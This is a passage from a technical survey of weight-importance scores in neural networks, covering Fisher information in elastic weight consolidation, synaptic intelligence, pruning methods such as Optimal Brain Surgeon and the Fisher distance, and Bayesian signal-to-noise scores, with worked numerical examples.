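| Batched (128) | 99.11 ± 0.16 | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 667 |
| No protection | 85.41 ± 0.88 | 69.53 ± 1.34 | 627 |

Using any protection helps far more than choosing one version of the Fisher score over another. On Split CIFAR-10, even the empirical Fisher beats no protection by 13.8 points, about nine times the standard error of the difference.

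On Split CIFAR-10, an advantage of a point or so for the exact computation is plausible, but these runs don't establish it. Van de Ven calls the advantage significant, but the exact version leads the empirical one by 1.63 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the runs are independent. That is 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about two. The lead over sampled labels is 1.2 standard errors. Pooling the two exact versions against the other three gives a lead of 1.3 points with a standard error of 0.6, which is at the threshold.

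On Split MNIST, where all five versions reach about 99%, the best value of $\lambda$ is orders of magnitude larger for the batched version than for the exact one. This is the difference expected from the $1/b$ factor if the gradients are averaged within each batch. Van de Ven's printed formula sums them, which would make the batched score larger, so his code presumably averages them. A researcher who copies $\lambda$ from a paper that used another version could end up with almost no protection, or with a network too rigid to learn the new task.

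On Split CIFAR-10, the full exact computation adds 345 seconds to the training time, while using only 500 examples adds 41 seconds, with no clear loss of accuracy. Van de Ven recommends saving time by using fewer examples rather than an approximate formula.

### Why the labels in the data can mislead

In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) argued that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture curvature, and that the conditions under which it approaches the true Fisher are unlikely to hold in practice. People usually defend the empirical Fisher by saying that a well-trained model's probabilities match the real label frequencies, which would make it equal to the true Fisher.

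In the two-class example, this defence requires one training image in a hundred to have the other label. Networks often fit their training data much better than that. If the network gives 0.99 to the right class on every image, the empirical Fisher is 0.0001, while the exact value is 0.0099. The error also varies with confidence. The empirical value is 1/9 of the exact one at a probability of 0.9 and 1/999 at 0.999, so a larger $\lambda$ can't correct the error as it could if the error were uniform.

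Wrong labels raise the score instead. An image labelled class 2 that the network assigns to class 1 with probability 0.99 contributes 0.9801, as much as 9,801 correctly labelled images classified with the same confidence. The exact Fisher gives 0.0099 whether the label is right or wrong, because it doesn't use the label.

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, measured this effect in a small two-class network after flipping 5% of the training labels. The mislabelled examples supplied 78% of the empirical Fisher summed over all weights. To correct this, Wiest divides each example's squared gradient by the squared size of the loss gradient at the network's output, plus a small constant. This removes most of the effect of confidence, and it reduced the mislabelled examples' share to 5%.

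Wiest then compared several scores on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 kinds of object, split into ten tasks. Final accuracy was 64.2% with the empirical Fisher and 64.8% with the sampled version, a difference well within the uncertainty. The normalised score reached 66.2%, 2.0 points above the empirical Fisher (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). All three did best at the strongest penalty Wiest allowed, so their ranking might change with a wider range. On a sequence of language tasks the scores were indistinguishable, but ordinary training without protection did about as well, so there was little forgetting to prevent.

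These results suggest that replacing true labels with sampled ones isn't enough to fix EWC. The exact Fisher also shrinks as the network becomes confident, though more slowly than the empirical Fisher. When the network gives the true label a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, the exact Fisher is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$ and the empirical Fisher to $\varepsilon^2$. A small score correctly means that a small change in the weights will barely affect the output, but later training may change the weights enough for the network to forget the example.

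*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) proposes a different remedy, reversing the sign of the network's class scores before computing the gradient. A confident correct answer then produces a gradient as large as a confident mistake normally would. In the two-class example, the squared gradient rises from 0.0001 to 0.9801. The result no longer estimates Fisher information, since it is largest where the exact value is close to zero.

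On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, split into a first task of 50 classes and ten later tasks of five each, this raised final accuracy from 5.8% to 58.9%. The network had to choose among all the classes seen so far, which is a much harder test than van de Ven's. The improvement may be so large partly because the baseline was weak, since Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, whose version of EWC uses batched gradients. In Wiest's broader comparison, the same remedy scored below ordinary EWC on ImageNet-R (56.9% against 59.8%) but far above it on an image segmentation task.

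Very small scores can also lead people to change the method when changing $\lambda$ might be enough. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that squared batch gradients were close to zero after training, which left the penalty at about a ten-thousandth of the data loss. The paper therefore computed the score at the tenth pass through the data, before the network had converged. Its penalty formula has no $\lambda$, and adding a large one might have restored the protection without measuring importance on a half-trained network.

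### The noise from sampling labels

Sampled labels give an estimate that is right on average but can be very noisy. Soen and Sun (2024), in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, compared two such estimates. One averages the squared first derivative of the log-probability, as van de Ven's sampled version does, and the other averages the negative second derivative. For smooth networks both have the same expected value, and for a given input the variance of each is inversely proportional to the number of labels drawn.

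The variance of the squared first derivative grows with the fourth power of the slope of the network's outputs. The variance of the second-derivative estimator depends on how much those outputs curve as the weight changes, and is zero if they are linear in the weight. They are linear in the two-class example, so the second-derivative estimator gives 0.0099 for either label. A single squared first derivative has a standard deviation of 0.098, about ten times the quantity it estimates.

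Second derivatives take more computation, though, and can give a negative estimate of a quantity that is never negative. The estimates are also biased for networks built from ReLUs, such as Van de Ven's digit network. ReLUs output zero for any negative input, so their response has a kink.

The noise is worst in confident networks. If a network gives 0.9999 to one class on each of 10,000 images, the number in one Split CIFAR-10 task, sampling will select the other class about once. Nearly all of the estimated Fisher information then comes from that one image. Averaging over both labels leaves only the noise from the choice of images. This is a good reason to prefer 500 exact calculations to 10,000 sampled ones, even if van de Ven's accuracies don't distinguish them.

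### Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses

Two other scores for protecting weights started from different ideas. At each training step, *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017) multiplies a weight's gradient by the change in the weight to estimate how much that change lowered the loss. It adds up these estimates and divides the total by the sum of a small constant and the square of the distance the weight has moved since training began.

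Memory Aware Synapses, from 2018, measures the sensitivity of the output after training and needs no labels. If $q(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \|q(x)\|^2}{\partial w_i}\right|$$

Benzing (2020) showed that both are close to the square root of the Fisher information. The paper was first titled *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* and was published in 2022 as *Unifying Importance Based Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*.

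For Synaptic Intelligence, the connection comes from a bias. The method multiplies the weight update by a gradient estimate from the same small batch of examples, so the batch's noise enters both factors. Suppose the true gradient is 0.1, but batches give 1.1 or −0.9 with equal probability. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 1, the estimated contribution averages $(1.21 + 0.81)/2 = 1.01$. The true value is $0.1^2 = 0.01$, and the difference of 1.00 is the variance of the noise.

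In Benzing's experiments, the bias was five to six times as large as the rest of the score. Removing it by using separate batches for the two factors lowered accuracy on a series of CIFAR tasks from 74.4% to 72.5%. Using only the bias as the score gave 75.1%. The method therefore seems to work because it measures gradient noise, although it was designed to measure each weight's contribution to learning.

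The square root comes from Adam, the training algorithm used in those experiments. Adam keeps a running average $v$ of each weight's squared batch gradient and divides the update by $\sqrt v$. Each estimated contribution is therefore a sum of squared gradients divided by $\sqrt v$, which is roughly proportional to $v/\sqrt v = \sqrt v$. Since $v$ is a rough estimate of Fisher information, *Fishers for Free?* (2025) uses it directly in EWC. Both $v$ and an ordinary Fisher estimate worked significantly better than protecting every weight equally.

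Memory Aware Synapses also approximates the square root of the Fisher, but for a different reason. When the network is confident, the most likely class dominates the formula, and the score is nearly proportional to the mean absolute gradient. If the gradients are normally distributed with mean zero, the mean absolute gradient is 0.8 times the root mean square. The regression shows the same pattern, with a constant of 0.64. Benzing found correlations between Memory Aware Synapses and $\sqrt{F_{ii}}$ of about 0.9 on scrambled versions of MNIST and close to 1 on CIFAR.

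Taking a square root doesn't change the ranking of the weights, but it does change the penalty, which depends on the sizes of the scores. EWC penalizes a change to A 100 times as heavily as the same change to B, while a penalty based on the square root penalizes it only 10 times as heavily. This made little difference in Benzing's CIFAR tests, where Memory Aware Synapses reached 73.7%, $\sqrt{F_{ii}}$ 73.5% and $F_{ii}$ 73.1%.

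Later results fit this picture less well. Memory Aware Synapses scored 18 points below the empirical Fisher in Wiest's ImageNet-R test, but above EWC in most of Liu and Chang's tests. One possible reason is that some implementations use raw class scores instead of probabilities. Liu and Chang point out that a class with a score of −20 has almost no chance of being selected, and changing the score to −19 would hardly matter, yet the raw-score version strongly protects the weights that produce it. Benzing found that the two versions performed equally well, but on smaller networks.

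### When the old task has not reached an optimum

Like diagonal Hessian saliency, EWC's penalty has no first-order term, so it assumes that training on the old task reached an optimum. Wang, Zhang and Zheng (2025) object in *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* that Fisher scores ignore this term even where the gradient is substantial, particularly when a model starts training on new data.

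For EWC, the new task's slope is not a problem, because the objective contains the whole of $L_{\text{new}}$. The objection does apply if training on the old task stopped early. Suppose training left weight A at 0.09 when its best value was 0.1. The slope of the old loss at 0.09 is −1. Raising A by 0.01 lowers the old loss by 0.005, while lowering A by 0.01 raises it by 0.015, but EWC adds the same penalty of 0.005 for either move.

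Wang and colleagues use their argument to choose which weights to train on a new task. Their score divides the absolute mean gradient by the root of the mean squared gradient, both on the new data. Gradients of +1 and −1 give a score of 0, although their empirical Fisher is 1. If the gradient is 0.01 on every example, the score is 1 and the empirical Fisher is 0.0001. A high score therefore means that the gradients on most examples push the weight in the same direction.

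They compared this score with the empirical Fisher by training only the top 0.1% of weights under each, on three language models with three task orders. Their score gave a higher final average in six of the nine comparisons, and its mean advantage across all nine was 3.5 points. It also reduced forgetting of earlier tasks in eight comparisons and preserved more of the models' programming ability in eight.

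This supports including the slope when choosing weights to train, though each comparison used a single random seed. It is only indirect evidence about EWC, which uses the score to choose which weights to hold still. A direct test would compare EWC with and without the old task's average slope in its penalty, on networks stopped at different stages of training.

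## Deleting weights from image classifiers: curvature with and without the weight's size

EWC's score can ignore a weight's size, but pruning sets the weight to zero, so a pruning score has to include its size. In the four-weight regression, pruning by Fisher information alone would delete B first, although deleting B raises the loss more than deleting any other weight.

Magnitude pruning, the most widely used method, ignores curvature and deletes the smallest weights, so it requires no data or gradients. In the regression it deletes A first, which is the single deletion that raises the loss least. But it would still delete A first if A's input had a variance of 10,000 instead of 100, and the loss would then rise by 50.

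### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun and colleagues proposed their saliency, $\tfrac12 H_{ii}w_i^2$, as a replacement for magnitude. To get the curvatures cheaply, they passed second derivatives backwards through the network, much as training does with first derivatives. If a weight multiplies the output $z_j$ of one unit and adds the result to the total input $a_i$ of another, its curvature on one example is

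$$H_{ii} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial a_i^2}\,z_j^2$$

Computing this for every weight takes about as much computation as the gradient does. The full procedure is to train the network, delete some of the weights with the lowest saliency, retrain and repeat.

Their digit network had 2,578 adjustable weights, which controlled about 100,000 connections because many connections shared a weight. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the training error significantly less than deleting them in order of size. Random deletion raised it too much to plot on the same chart. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 weights (60%) and keep almost the same error on both training and test images. The sum of the saliencies had predicted the loss accurately for up to about half that many deletions.

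They also used the saliencies to redesign an earlier network with 10,000 weights. Large groups of weights were expendable, and removing the second-to-last layer halved the size of the network. The squared error rose tenfold on the training images and by 50% on the test images, yet the network misclassified fewer test images than before.

### Optimal Brain Surgeon and Optimal Brain Apoptosis

Hassibi and Stork adjusted the remaining weights at the moment of deletion instead of retraining them afterwards. To delete weight $q$, they looked for the set of changes $\delta$ that raises the loss least while moving that weight to zero:

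$$\min_\delta\ \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta_q = -w_q$$

The solution is

$$\delta = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q$$

where $H^{-1}e_q$ is column $q$ of the inverse Hessian. Substituting this into the loss gives the increase quoted earlier, $w_q^2/(2[H^{-1}]_{qq})$.

For C in the regression, the column has 12.56 in C's position, −12.44 in D's and zeros elsewhere. Deleting C therefore raises D by $12.44/12.56 = 0.99$, from 1 to 1.99, and leaves A and B unchanged. Refitting the model without C would give the same weights, but the formula needs no further training. If the Hessian is diagonal, the formula changes no other weight and reduces to the saliency from *Optimal Brain Damage*. If all the curvatures are also equal, it ranks weights by size, as magnitude pruning does.

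Inverting a large Hessian directly takes a lot of computation, so Hassibi and Stork built up the inverse one training example at a time. They approximated the Hessian by averaging products of the output's first derivatives, which for squared error gives the Fisher information matrix. On three small benchmark tasks based on logical rules, their method cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with no loss of accuracy and no retraining. With retraining, it cut a network for pronouncing written English from 5,546 weights to 1,560, and test error fell by about 11%.

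However, the inverse has an entry for every pair of weights. It has 6.6 million entries for the digit network and about 300 billion for a network with 546,000 weights, which is a tiny network by current standards.

*Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a recent descendant, scores weight $i$ by $\sum_j H_{ij}w_iw_j$. A Hessian-vector product, which multiplies the Hessian by a list of numbers without building the matrix, can compute this sum for every weight at once. The score measures a weight's contribution to the effect of shrinking all the weights together, which differs from the effect of deleting that weight alone.

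Their formulas leave out the cross terms between weights in the same layer, so they would miss the interaction between C and D. They also hold the slope of the loss at each layer's output fixed, so they lose part of the terms they do include. For a chain of two weights with output $uvx$, error $r$ and loss $r^2/2$, the true cross term is $\partial^2L/\partial u\,\partial v = x^2uv - rx$, but the formula keeps only $-rx$, which is zero wherever the network fits the target exactly.

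The method still prunes well. ResNet-20, a small image network, kept 86.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the method deleted 90% of its weights, against 67.0% with magnitude pruning. For this test, Sun and colleagues added each weight's magnitude to its score because some weights had gradients of zero. In the same test, pruning by diagonal Hessian saliency or by a first-order score reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of guessing, after deleting only a tenth of the weights. This conflicts so sharply with the older results that it probably reflects how Sun and colleagues implemented those two scores.

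### The Fisher distance

Berman and colleagues return to scoring one weight at a time, but they measure the change in the network's predictions instead of the change in loss. They treat the possible settings of the weights as points in a space where two settings are close if they give similar predictions. The length $ds$ of a very small step is

$$ds^2 = \sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,dw_i\,dw_j$$

where $F_{ij}$ is the full Fisher information matrix. As for a single weight, half of $ds^2$ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions.

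Adding up the small steps along a path gives its length. If pruning moves weight $k$ to zero and nothing else changes, every term except $F_{kk}$ drops out. For a positive weight, the length is

$$d_k = \int_0^{w_k}\sqrt{F_{kk}(t)}\,dt$$

where $F_{kk}(t)$ is the Fisher information when weight $k$ has the value $t$. If this is the same all along the path, the square root comes out of the integral, leaving the Fisher distance, $|w_k|\sqrt{F_{kk}}$. Magnitude pruning keeps only the first factor and pruning by Fisher information alone keeps only the second. (Wanda, a pruning method for language models, multiplies the weight by the size of its input instead.)

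The distance depends on whether the other weights stay fixed. If they could move too, and the Fisher information were constant, the distance to the nearest model in which weight $k$ is zero would be $|w_k|/\sqrt{[F^{-1}]_{kk}}$. Half the square of this distance is Hassibi and Stork's formula with Fisher information in place of the Hessian. For C, the distance falls from 2 to 0.28, which is its signal-to-noise ratio divided by $\sqrt n$. Berman and colleagues don't adjust the remaining weights after a deletion, so 2 is the appropriate value for a single deletion.

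Assuming constant Fisher information can greatly underestimate the distance in a confident model. Suppose a two-class model has a single weight of 4 and an input that is always 1, so it gives class 1 a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-4}) = 0.982$. Its Fisher information is $p(1-p) = 0.0177$, which gives a distance of $4\sqrt{0.0177} = 0.53$ if treated as constant. But the Fisher information rises to 0.25 as the weight approaches zero, and the full integral gives a distance of 1.30.

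Measuring the distance along the whole path doesn't necessarily predict the increase in loss exactly either. If the labels follow the model's original probabilities, deleting the weight raises the loss by 0.60. Half the squared distance is 0.14 if the Fisher information is treated as constant and 0.85 with the full integral.

Berman and colleagues tested four versions, all using the true Fisher information rather than the empirical version:

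- The one-shot version computes the Fisher information once, before any deletion.
- The iterative version recomputes it after each round of deletions.
- The exact version also moves each remaining weight separately through several values between its current value and zero. It averages the Fisher information at those points, takes the square root and multiplies by the weight's size.
- The global version shrinks all the weights together and computes the Fisher information at a few points on the way. One set of calculations then serves every weight, but the path is no longer the one that a single deletion follows.

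### Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

They pruned two kinds of network on MNIST and CIFAR-10. One was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 64 units, which has 55,050 weights for MNIST and 201,482 for CIFAR-10. The other was a small vision transformer with about 540,000 weights, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a language model processes words. For each combination of network and dataset, they trained five networks from different random seeds. They then deleted weights in steps of 10% of the total until no prunable weights were left, ranking the weights of all layers together. They never retrained the networks, because retraining could have hidden a bad ranking.

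The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction of weights deleted, averaged over the five seeds. Accuracy is divided by its value before pruning, so an area of 1 would mean no loss of accuracy until the last weight was deleted.

| | Fully connected, MNIST | Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | Transformer, MNIST | Transformer, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before pruning (%) | 97.6 | 50.5 | 98.7 | 81.2 |
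| Magnitude | 0.907 | 0.633 | 0.764 | 0.678 |
| Fisher information alone | 0.743 | 0.634 | 0.565 | 0.484 |
| Fisher distance, one-shot | 0.891 | 0.890 | 0.783 | 0.751 |
| Fisher distance, iterative | 0.924 | 0.893 | 0.865 | 0.791 |
| Fisher distance, global | 0.930 | 0.892 | 0.837 | 0.759 |
| Fisher distance, exact | 0.928 | 0.892 | 0.867 | 0.791 |

Fisher information alone scores 0.82, 1.00, 0.74 and 0.71 times as high as magnitude pruning, in column order, and the best version of the Fisher distance scores 1.02, 1.41, 1.14 and 1.17 times as high. Deleting half the transformer's weights by Fisher information alone leaves it with 29% of its original accuracy on CIFAR-10, while every version of the distance leaves it with more than 94%. The ordering barely changes under the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is zero for a network that gives the same answer to every image.

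But combining the two factors doesn't always help. On MNIST, the one-shot distance does worse than magnitude in the fully connected network (0.891 against 0.907), a gap of about three standard errors. The task leaves little room for improvement, since magnitude pruning keeps 97% of the original accuracy after 70% of the weights are removed.

Recomputing the Fisher information reverses that result and also helps both transformers. One likely reason is that deleting a weight can make others useless. In the chain with output $uvx$, deleting $u$ leaves $v$ with no effect, so the Fisher information of $v$ falls to zero. The iterative version then deletes $v$ next without changing the output, while the one-shot version may keep $v$ because of its old score.

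Recomputing doesn't detect every interaction, though. In the regression, D's Fisher information stays at 4 after C is deleted, but deleting D now raises the loss by 5.96 instead of 2. The extra 3.96 comes from the slope of the loss, which is no longer zero, and the Fisher distance has no term for the slope.

The exact version brings almost no further benefit. It beats the iterative version by more than the noise only for the fully connected network on MNIST, where its lead is 0.004 and the global version does at least as well. On the transformers, one full run of deletions took the exact version 3.4 days for MNIST and 4.6 days for CIFAR-10 on 128 processor cores, while the iterative version took about 37 seconds. Using 17 points along each path instead of 2 didn't improve accuracy either.

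Fisher information in these networks seems to vary little as one weight goes to zero, unlike in the two-class example, where a single weight controls the whole output. The global version does worse on the transformers, probably because shrinking all the weights flattens the attention, which leaves the network very different from one with a single weight deleted.

### How far the results reach

The poor results for Fisher information alone don't apply to all earlier Fisher pruning, because some of it also used the weight's size. *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning* (Theis, Korshunova and colleagues, 2018) scored each weight by half its square times its empirical Fisher information. Apart from the choice of labels, this ranks weights the same way as the one-shot Fisher distance. Theis and colleagues also updated their scores during pruning. Berman and colleagues mainly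 add the geometric derivation, the versions that follow a path, and a direct test of leaving out the weight's size.

The confusion may come from the way Theis and colleagues pruned whole channels. They put a gate on each channel, as Michel and colleagues did for attention heads, and scored the channel by half the mean squared derivative with respect to the gate. The gate's value is 1, so its square drops out of the formula. Fisher information alone therefore equals the squared Fisher distance for a gate, but for an ordinary weight it must be multiplied by the weight's square.

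Theis and colleagues also found that adding the first-order term made pruning worse, whereas *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* found that it helped. The Fisher distance omits this term, so its results don't show whether adding it helps.

Berman and colleagues tested four networks. The largest has 545,930 weights, and one is only about 50% accurate before pruning. They suggest that similar pruning could make large language models cheaper to run, but tests on networks this small are weak evidence for that. Setting scattered weights to zero saves computing time only if the hardware and software can skip the zeros.

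All the versions also leave out the cross terms. The area under the curve gives equal weight to every level of pruning, so a score can gain a large advantage from levels at which the network is no longer usable.

Retraining may also shrink the differences. Sun and colleagues removed enough channels from ResNet-50 to make it run twice as fast, then retrained it. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 75.6% with their score, 75.3% with a first-order score and 75.1% with magnitude. These gaps are much smaller than most of those in the table, though the tests also differ in other ways.

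### Comparing weights in different layers

Berman and colleagues ranked all the weights in a network together, so scores had to be comparable between layers. In the fully connected network for CIFAR-10, fewer than 5,000 of the 201,482 weights lie beyond the first layer. If a score ranks these later weights too low, pruning could delete most of them early and cut off the output. This may partly explain why magnitude does so much worse than the Fisher distance in this network.

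The scale of a layer's weights is partly arbitrary. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed this for ReLU networks. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so we can multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing what the network computes. The first layer's gradients then shrink by a factor of 10 and its curvatures by a factor of 100, while the second layer's grow by the same factors.

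Take a single ReLU with an input of 1, an incoming weight $u=2$ and an outgoing weight $v=3$, so the output is 6. With unit Gaussian noise, as in the regression, the scores are:

| | $u$ | $v$ | $u$ rescaled | $v$ rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 3 | 20 | 0.3 |
| Mean absolute gradient | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.24 | 16 |
| Fisher information | 9 | 4 | 0.09 | 400 |
| Weight times mean absolute gradient | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
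| Fisher distance | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Deleting either weight sets the output to zero, so the two are equally important. Each score in the first three rows is higher for one weight than the other, and the order reverses after rescaling. The two products give both weights equal scores before and after rescaling. Diagonal Hessian saliency is also unaffected, because the squared weight cancels the change in curvature. Similarly, multiplying the query weights in attention by 10 and dividing the key weights by 10 leaves the attention scores the same.

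Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, had already used this property to measure the complexity of a whole network. Their measure is the square root of $\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}w_iw_j$, which they interpret as an approximate distance from the trained network to one with every weight at zero. In the example, the sum is 144 before and after rescaling. Each weight's squared Fisher distance contributes 36, and the cross terms contribute the other 72.

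Rescaling can hurt magnitude pruning in practice. In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) compared magnitude with a score that sums over all the routes from input to output through a weight. Each route contributes the product of the absolute weights along it, so $u$ and $v$ both score 6 here too. They pruned ResNet-18 on ImageNet with each score, reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training and retrained. Deleting between 10% and 80% of the weights gave the same accuracy with either score. When they randomly rescaled the trained network before pruning it, magnitude selected different weights and accuracy dropped sharply, while the route score selected the same weights as before.

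Since magnitude did equally well before the rescaling, ordinary training apparently doesn't make the scales uneven enough to cause serious problems in this network. Gonon and colleagues add that rescaling doesn't affect loss-based scores in theory, but does in practice. Adding the weight's magnitude to the score, as Sun and colleagues did when deleting single weights, also makes the score depend on scale.

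A score can pass the rescaling test and still rank units poorly across layers. Sun and colleagues removed units one at a time from a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-100 and computed the rank correlation between each score and the measured change in loss, both within each layer and across layers. For the last column, they first divided each layer's scores by the square root of the sum of their squares.

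| Score | Within layers | Across layers, raw | Across layers, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.271 | −0.247 | 0.433 |
| First-order score | 0.292 | −0.157 | 0.441 |
| Diagonal Hessian saliency | 0.287 | 0.275 | 0.541 |
| *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* | 0.443 | 0.444 | 0.492 |

The first-order score multiplies weight by gradient, so rescaling doesn't affect it, but its raw scores still put units from different layers in slightly the wrong order. Normalising improves every scoring method in the table, and diagonal Hessian saliency then performs best. On CIFAR-10, however, diagonal Hessian saliency is last of the four with the same normalisation, at 0.186.

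These correlations are far below the 0.93 to 0.999 that Molchanov and colleagues found with gates. The networks differ, but how each method combines weights probably matters too. Sun and colleagues summed the scores of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, whereas a gate derivative includes some of the interactions between weights.

In the worst case, pruning by a ranking across layers deletes a whole layer and makes the network untrainable. Gollini Navarrete, Cuadrado and colleagues (2025), in *Fishing For Cheap And Efficient Pruners At Initialization*, discuss this problem for networks pruned before training, where gradient-based scores tend to be too low in wide layers. In their tests on two image networks, training for one pass through the data before computing the scores was enough to avoid the problem.

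## Networks with uncertain weights: Bayesian scores and what they remove

The Fisher distance is close to a Bayesian score because Fisher information also determines how far a weight can move before the likelihood of the data falls sharply. A Bayesian treatment adds a prior, which can affect the ranking as much as the data do.

### Well-determined parameters and automatic relevance determination

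In the early 1990s, the physicist David MacKay worked out how to count the weights that a dataset actually determines. Suppose each weight has a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and let $\delta$ be the prior's precision, the reciprocal of its variance. With $n$ examples, the data add a precision of $nF_{ii}$. If the weights don't interact, the posterior precision is $nF_{ii}+\delta$, and the data's share of it is

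$$\gamma_i = \frac{nF_{ii}}{nF_{ii}+\delta}$$

The share is near 1 when the data largely determine the weight and near 0 when the prior does. The sum of the shares is the number of well-determined parameters. When weights interact, the sum uses the curvatures along independent directions (the eigenvalues of the Hessian) instead of those of single weights.

In the four-weight regression with 10 examples and $\delta=1$, the shares for A and B are 0.999 and 0.909. For C and D, the loss has a curvature of 7.96 in the direction where they rise together and 0.04 in the direction where one rises and the other falls. The shares for these two directions are 0.988 and 0.286. The four shares add up to about 3.2, which is the model's effective number of well-determined parameters.

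Automatic relevance determination, which MacKay developed with Radford Neal, gives each group of weights its own prior precision $\delta_g$. A group might be all the weights leaving one input. Training chooses each $\delta_g$ to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the weights that the prior allows. A very wide prior puts most of its probability on weights that fit badly, and a very narrow one excludes weights that fit well. At the best value,

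$$\delta_g = \frac{\gamma_g}{\sum_{i\in g} w_i^2}$$

where $\gamma_g$ is the group's number of well-determined parameters and $w_i$ is the posterior mean. If a group contributes little, its weights shrink, which raises $\delta_g$ and shrinks them further, sometimes all the way to zero. The prior precision is therefore an importance score for a whole component, with high values for the unimportant ones.

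If the data alone give a single weight an estimate $w$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, its best prior variance is $w^2-\sigma^2$. When this is negative, meaning the signal-to-noise ratio $|w|/\sigma$ is below 1, the best variance is zero and the weight is switched off. With 10 examples, C and D both have a ratio of 0.9, so the method switches off whichever it adjusts first. The other weight then rises to 1.99, which gives it a ratio of 12.6, and it stays. A ranking computed once would put both weights at the bottom and could delete both.

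### Learning a mean and a spread for each weight

Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for a network with millions of weights. Blundell and colleagues used variational inference, which picks a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. Their family gives each weight an independent Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. If $q$ is the resulting distribution over all the weights, training minimises

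$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior}) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(\text{data}\mid w)\right]$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, often called the complexity cost. The second measures how badly the network fits the data.

At each training step, the method draws a random number $\varepsilon_i$ for every weight from a standard normal distribution and runs the network with $w_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\varepsilon_i$. Ordinary backpropagation then gives the slope $g_i$ of the loss at the drawn weights. Apart from the complexity cost, the gradient for $\mu_i$ is $g_i$ and the gradient for $\sigma_i$ is $g_i\varepsilon_i$. Where the loss curves steeply upward, $g_i$ tends to have the same sign as $\varepsilon_i$, so their product is positive on average and training reduces $\sigma_i$. Where the loss is flat, the product averages about zero and the complexity cost increases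 $\sigma_i$ towards the prior's width.

Deleting a weight with a low signal-to-noise ratio removes its noise as well as its mean. Near an optimum, the noise adds $\tfrac12H_{ii}\sigma_i^2$ to the average loss, while fixing the weight at zero adds $\tfrac12H_{ii}\mu_i^2$. Deletion therefore changes the average loss by $\tfrac12H_{ii}(\mu_i^2-\sigma_i^2)$, which is a decrease whenever the ratio is below 1. This is the same cut-off as in automatic relevance determination.

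Blundell and colleagues tested this ranking on MNIST with a network of two hidden layers of 1,200 units each. They deleted the weights with the lowest ratios and did not retrain.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 million | 1.24% |
| 50% | 1.2 million | 1.24% |
| 75% | 600,000 | 1.24% |
| 95% | 120,000 | 1.29% |
| 98% | 48,000 | 1.39% |

Deleting 98% of the weights caused 15 more errors on the 10,000-image test set. The ratios formed two separate peaks, and the 75% cut-off fell between them. In an earlier study, Alex Graves had removed at most 11% of the weights from a network a twentieth of the size while keeping good test performance.

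The test shows that the network had many spare weights, but not that the spread helped find them, because Blundell and colleagues didn't try deleting weights by the size of the mean alone. Their prior also encouraged spare weights by mixing a wide Gaussian with a very narrow one that drew many weights towards zero. In another MNIST test, *Bayesian Neural Networks at Scale* (2020) found that accuracy began to fall after about 60% of the weights were removed.

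### When signal-to-noise and Fisher distance agree

The Laplace approximation, which EWC also uses, sets the spreads from the curvature at the trained weights instead of learning them. With a flat prior, Fisher information as the curvature and no cross terms, each weight has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{nF_{ii}}$, so

$$\frac{|w_i|}{\sigma_i} = \sqrt{n}\;|w_i|\sqrt{F_{ii}}$$

This signal-to-noise ratio is the Fisher distance multiplied by $\sqrt n$. Since $n$ is the same for every weight, the two scores always give the same ranking. The results that Berman and colleagues found for the one-shot Fisher distance therefore also hold for the signal-to-noise ratio, including that magnitude did slightly better in the fully connected MNIST network. The factor $\sqrt n$ matters only when deleting every weight whose ratio is below a fixed threshold, such as 1.

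With a strong prior, the Bayesian score no longer matches the Fisher distance. The score becomes $|w_i|\sqrt{nF_{ii}+\delta}$, and when $\delta$ is much larger than $nF_{ii}$ it ranks weights by size, as magnitude pruning does. For example, if two trained weights are 0.1 and 0.3 and their values of $nF_{ii}$ are 1,000 and 10, a flat prior gives them scores of 3.2 and 0.9. With $\delta = 1{,}000$ the scores are 4.5 and 9.5, so the order reverses. Unlike the Fisher distance, the score with a fixed prior also depends on the arbitrary scale of each layer.

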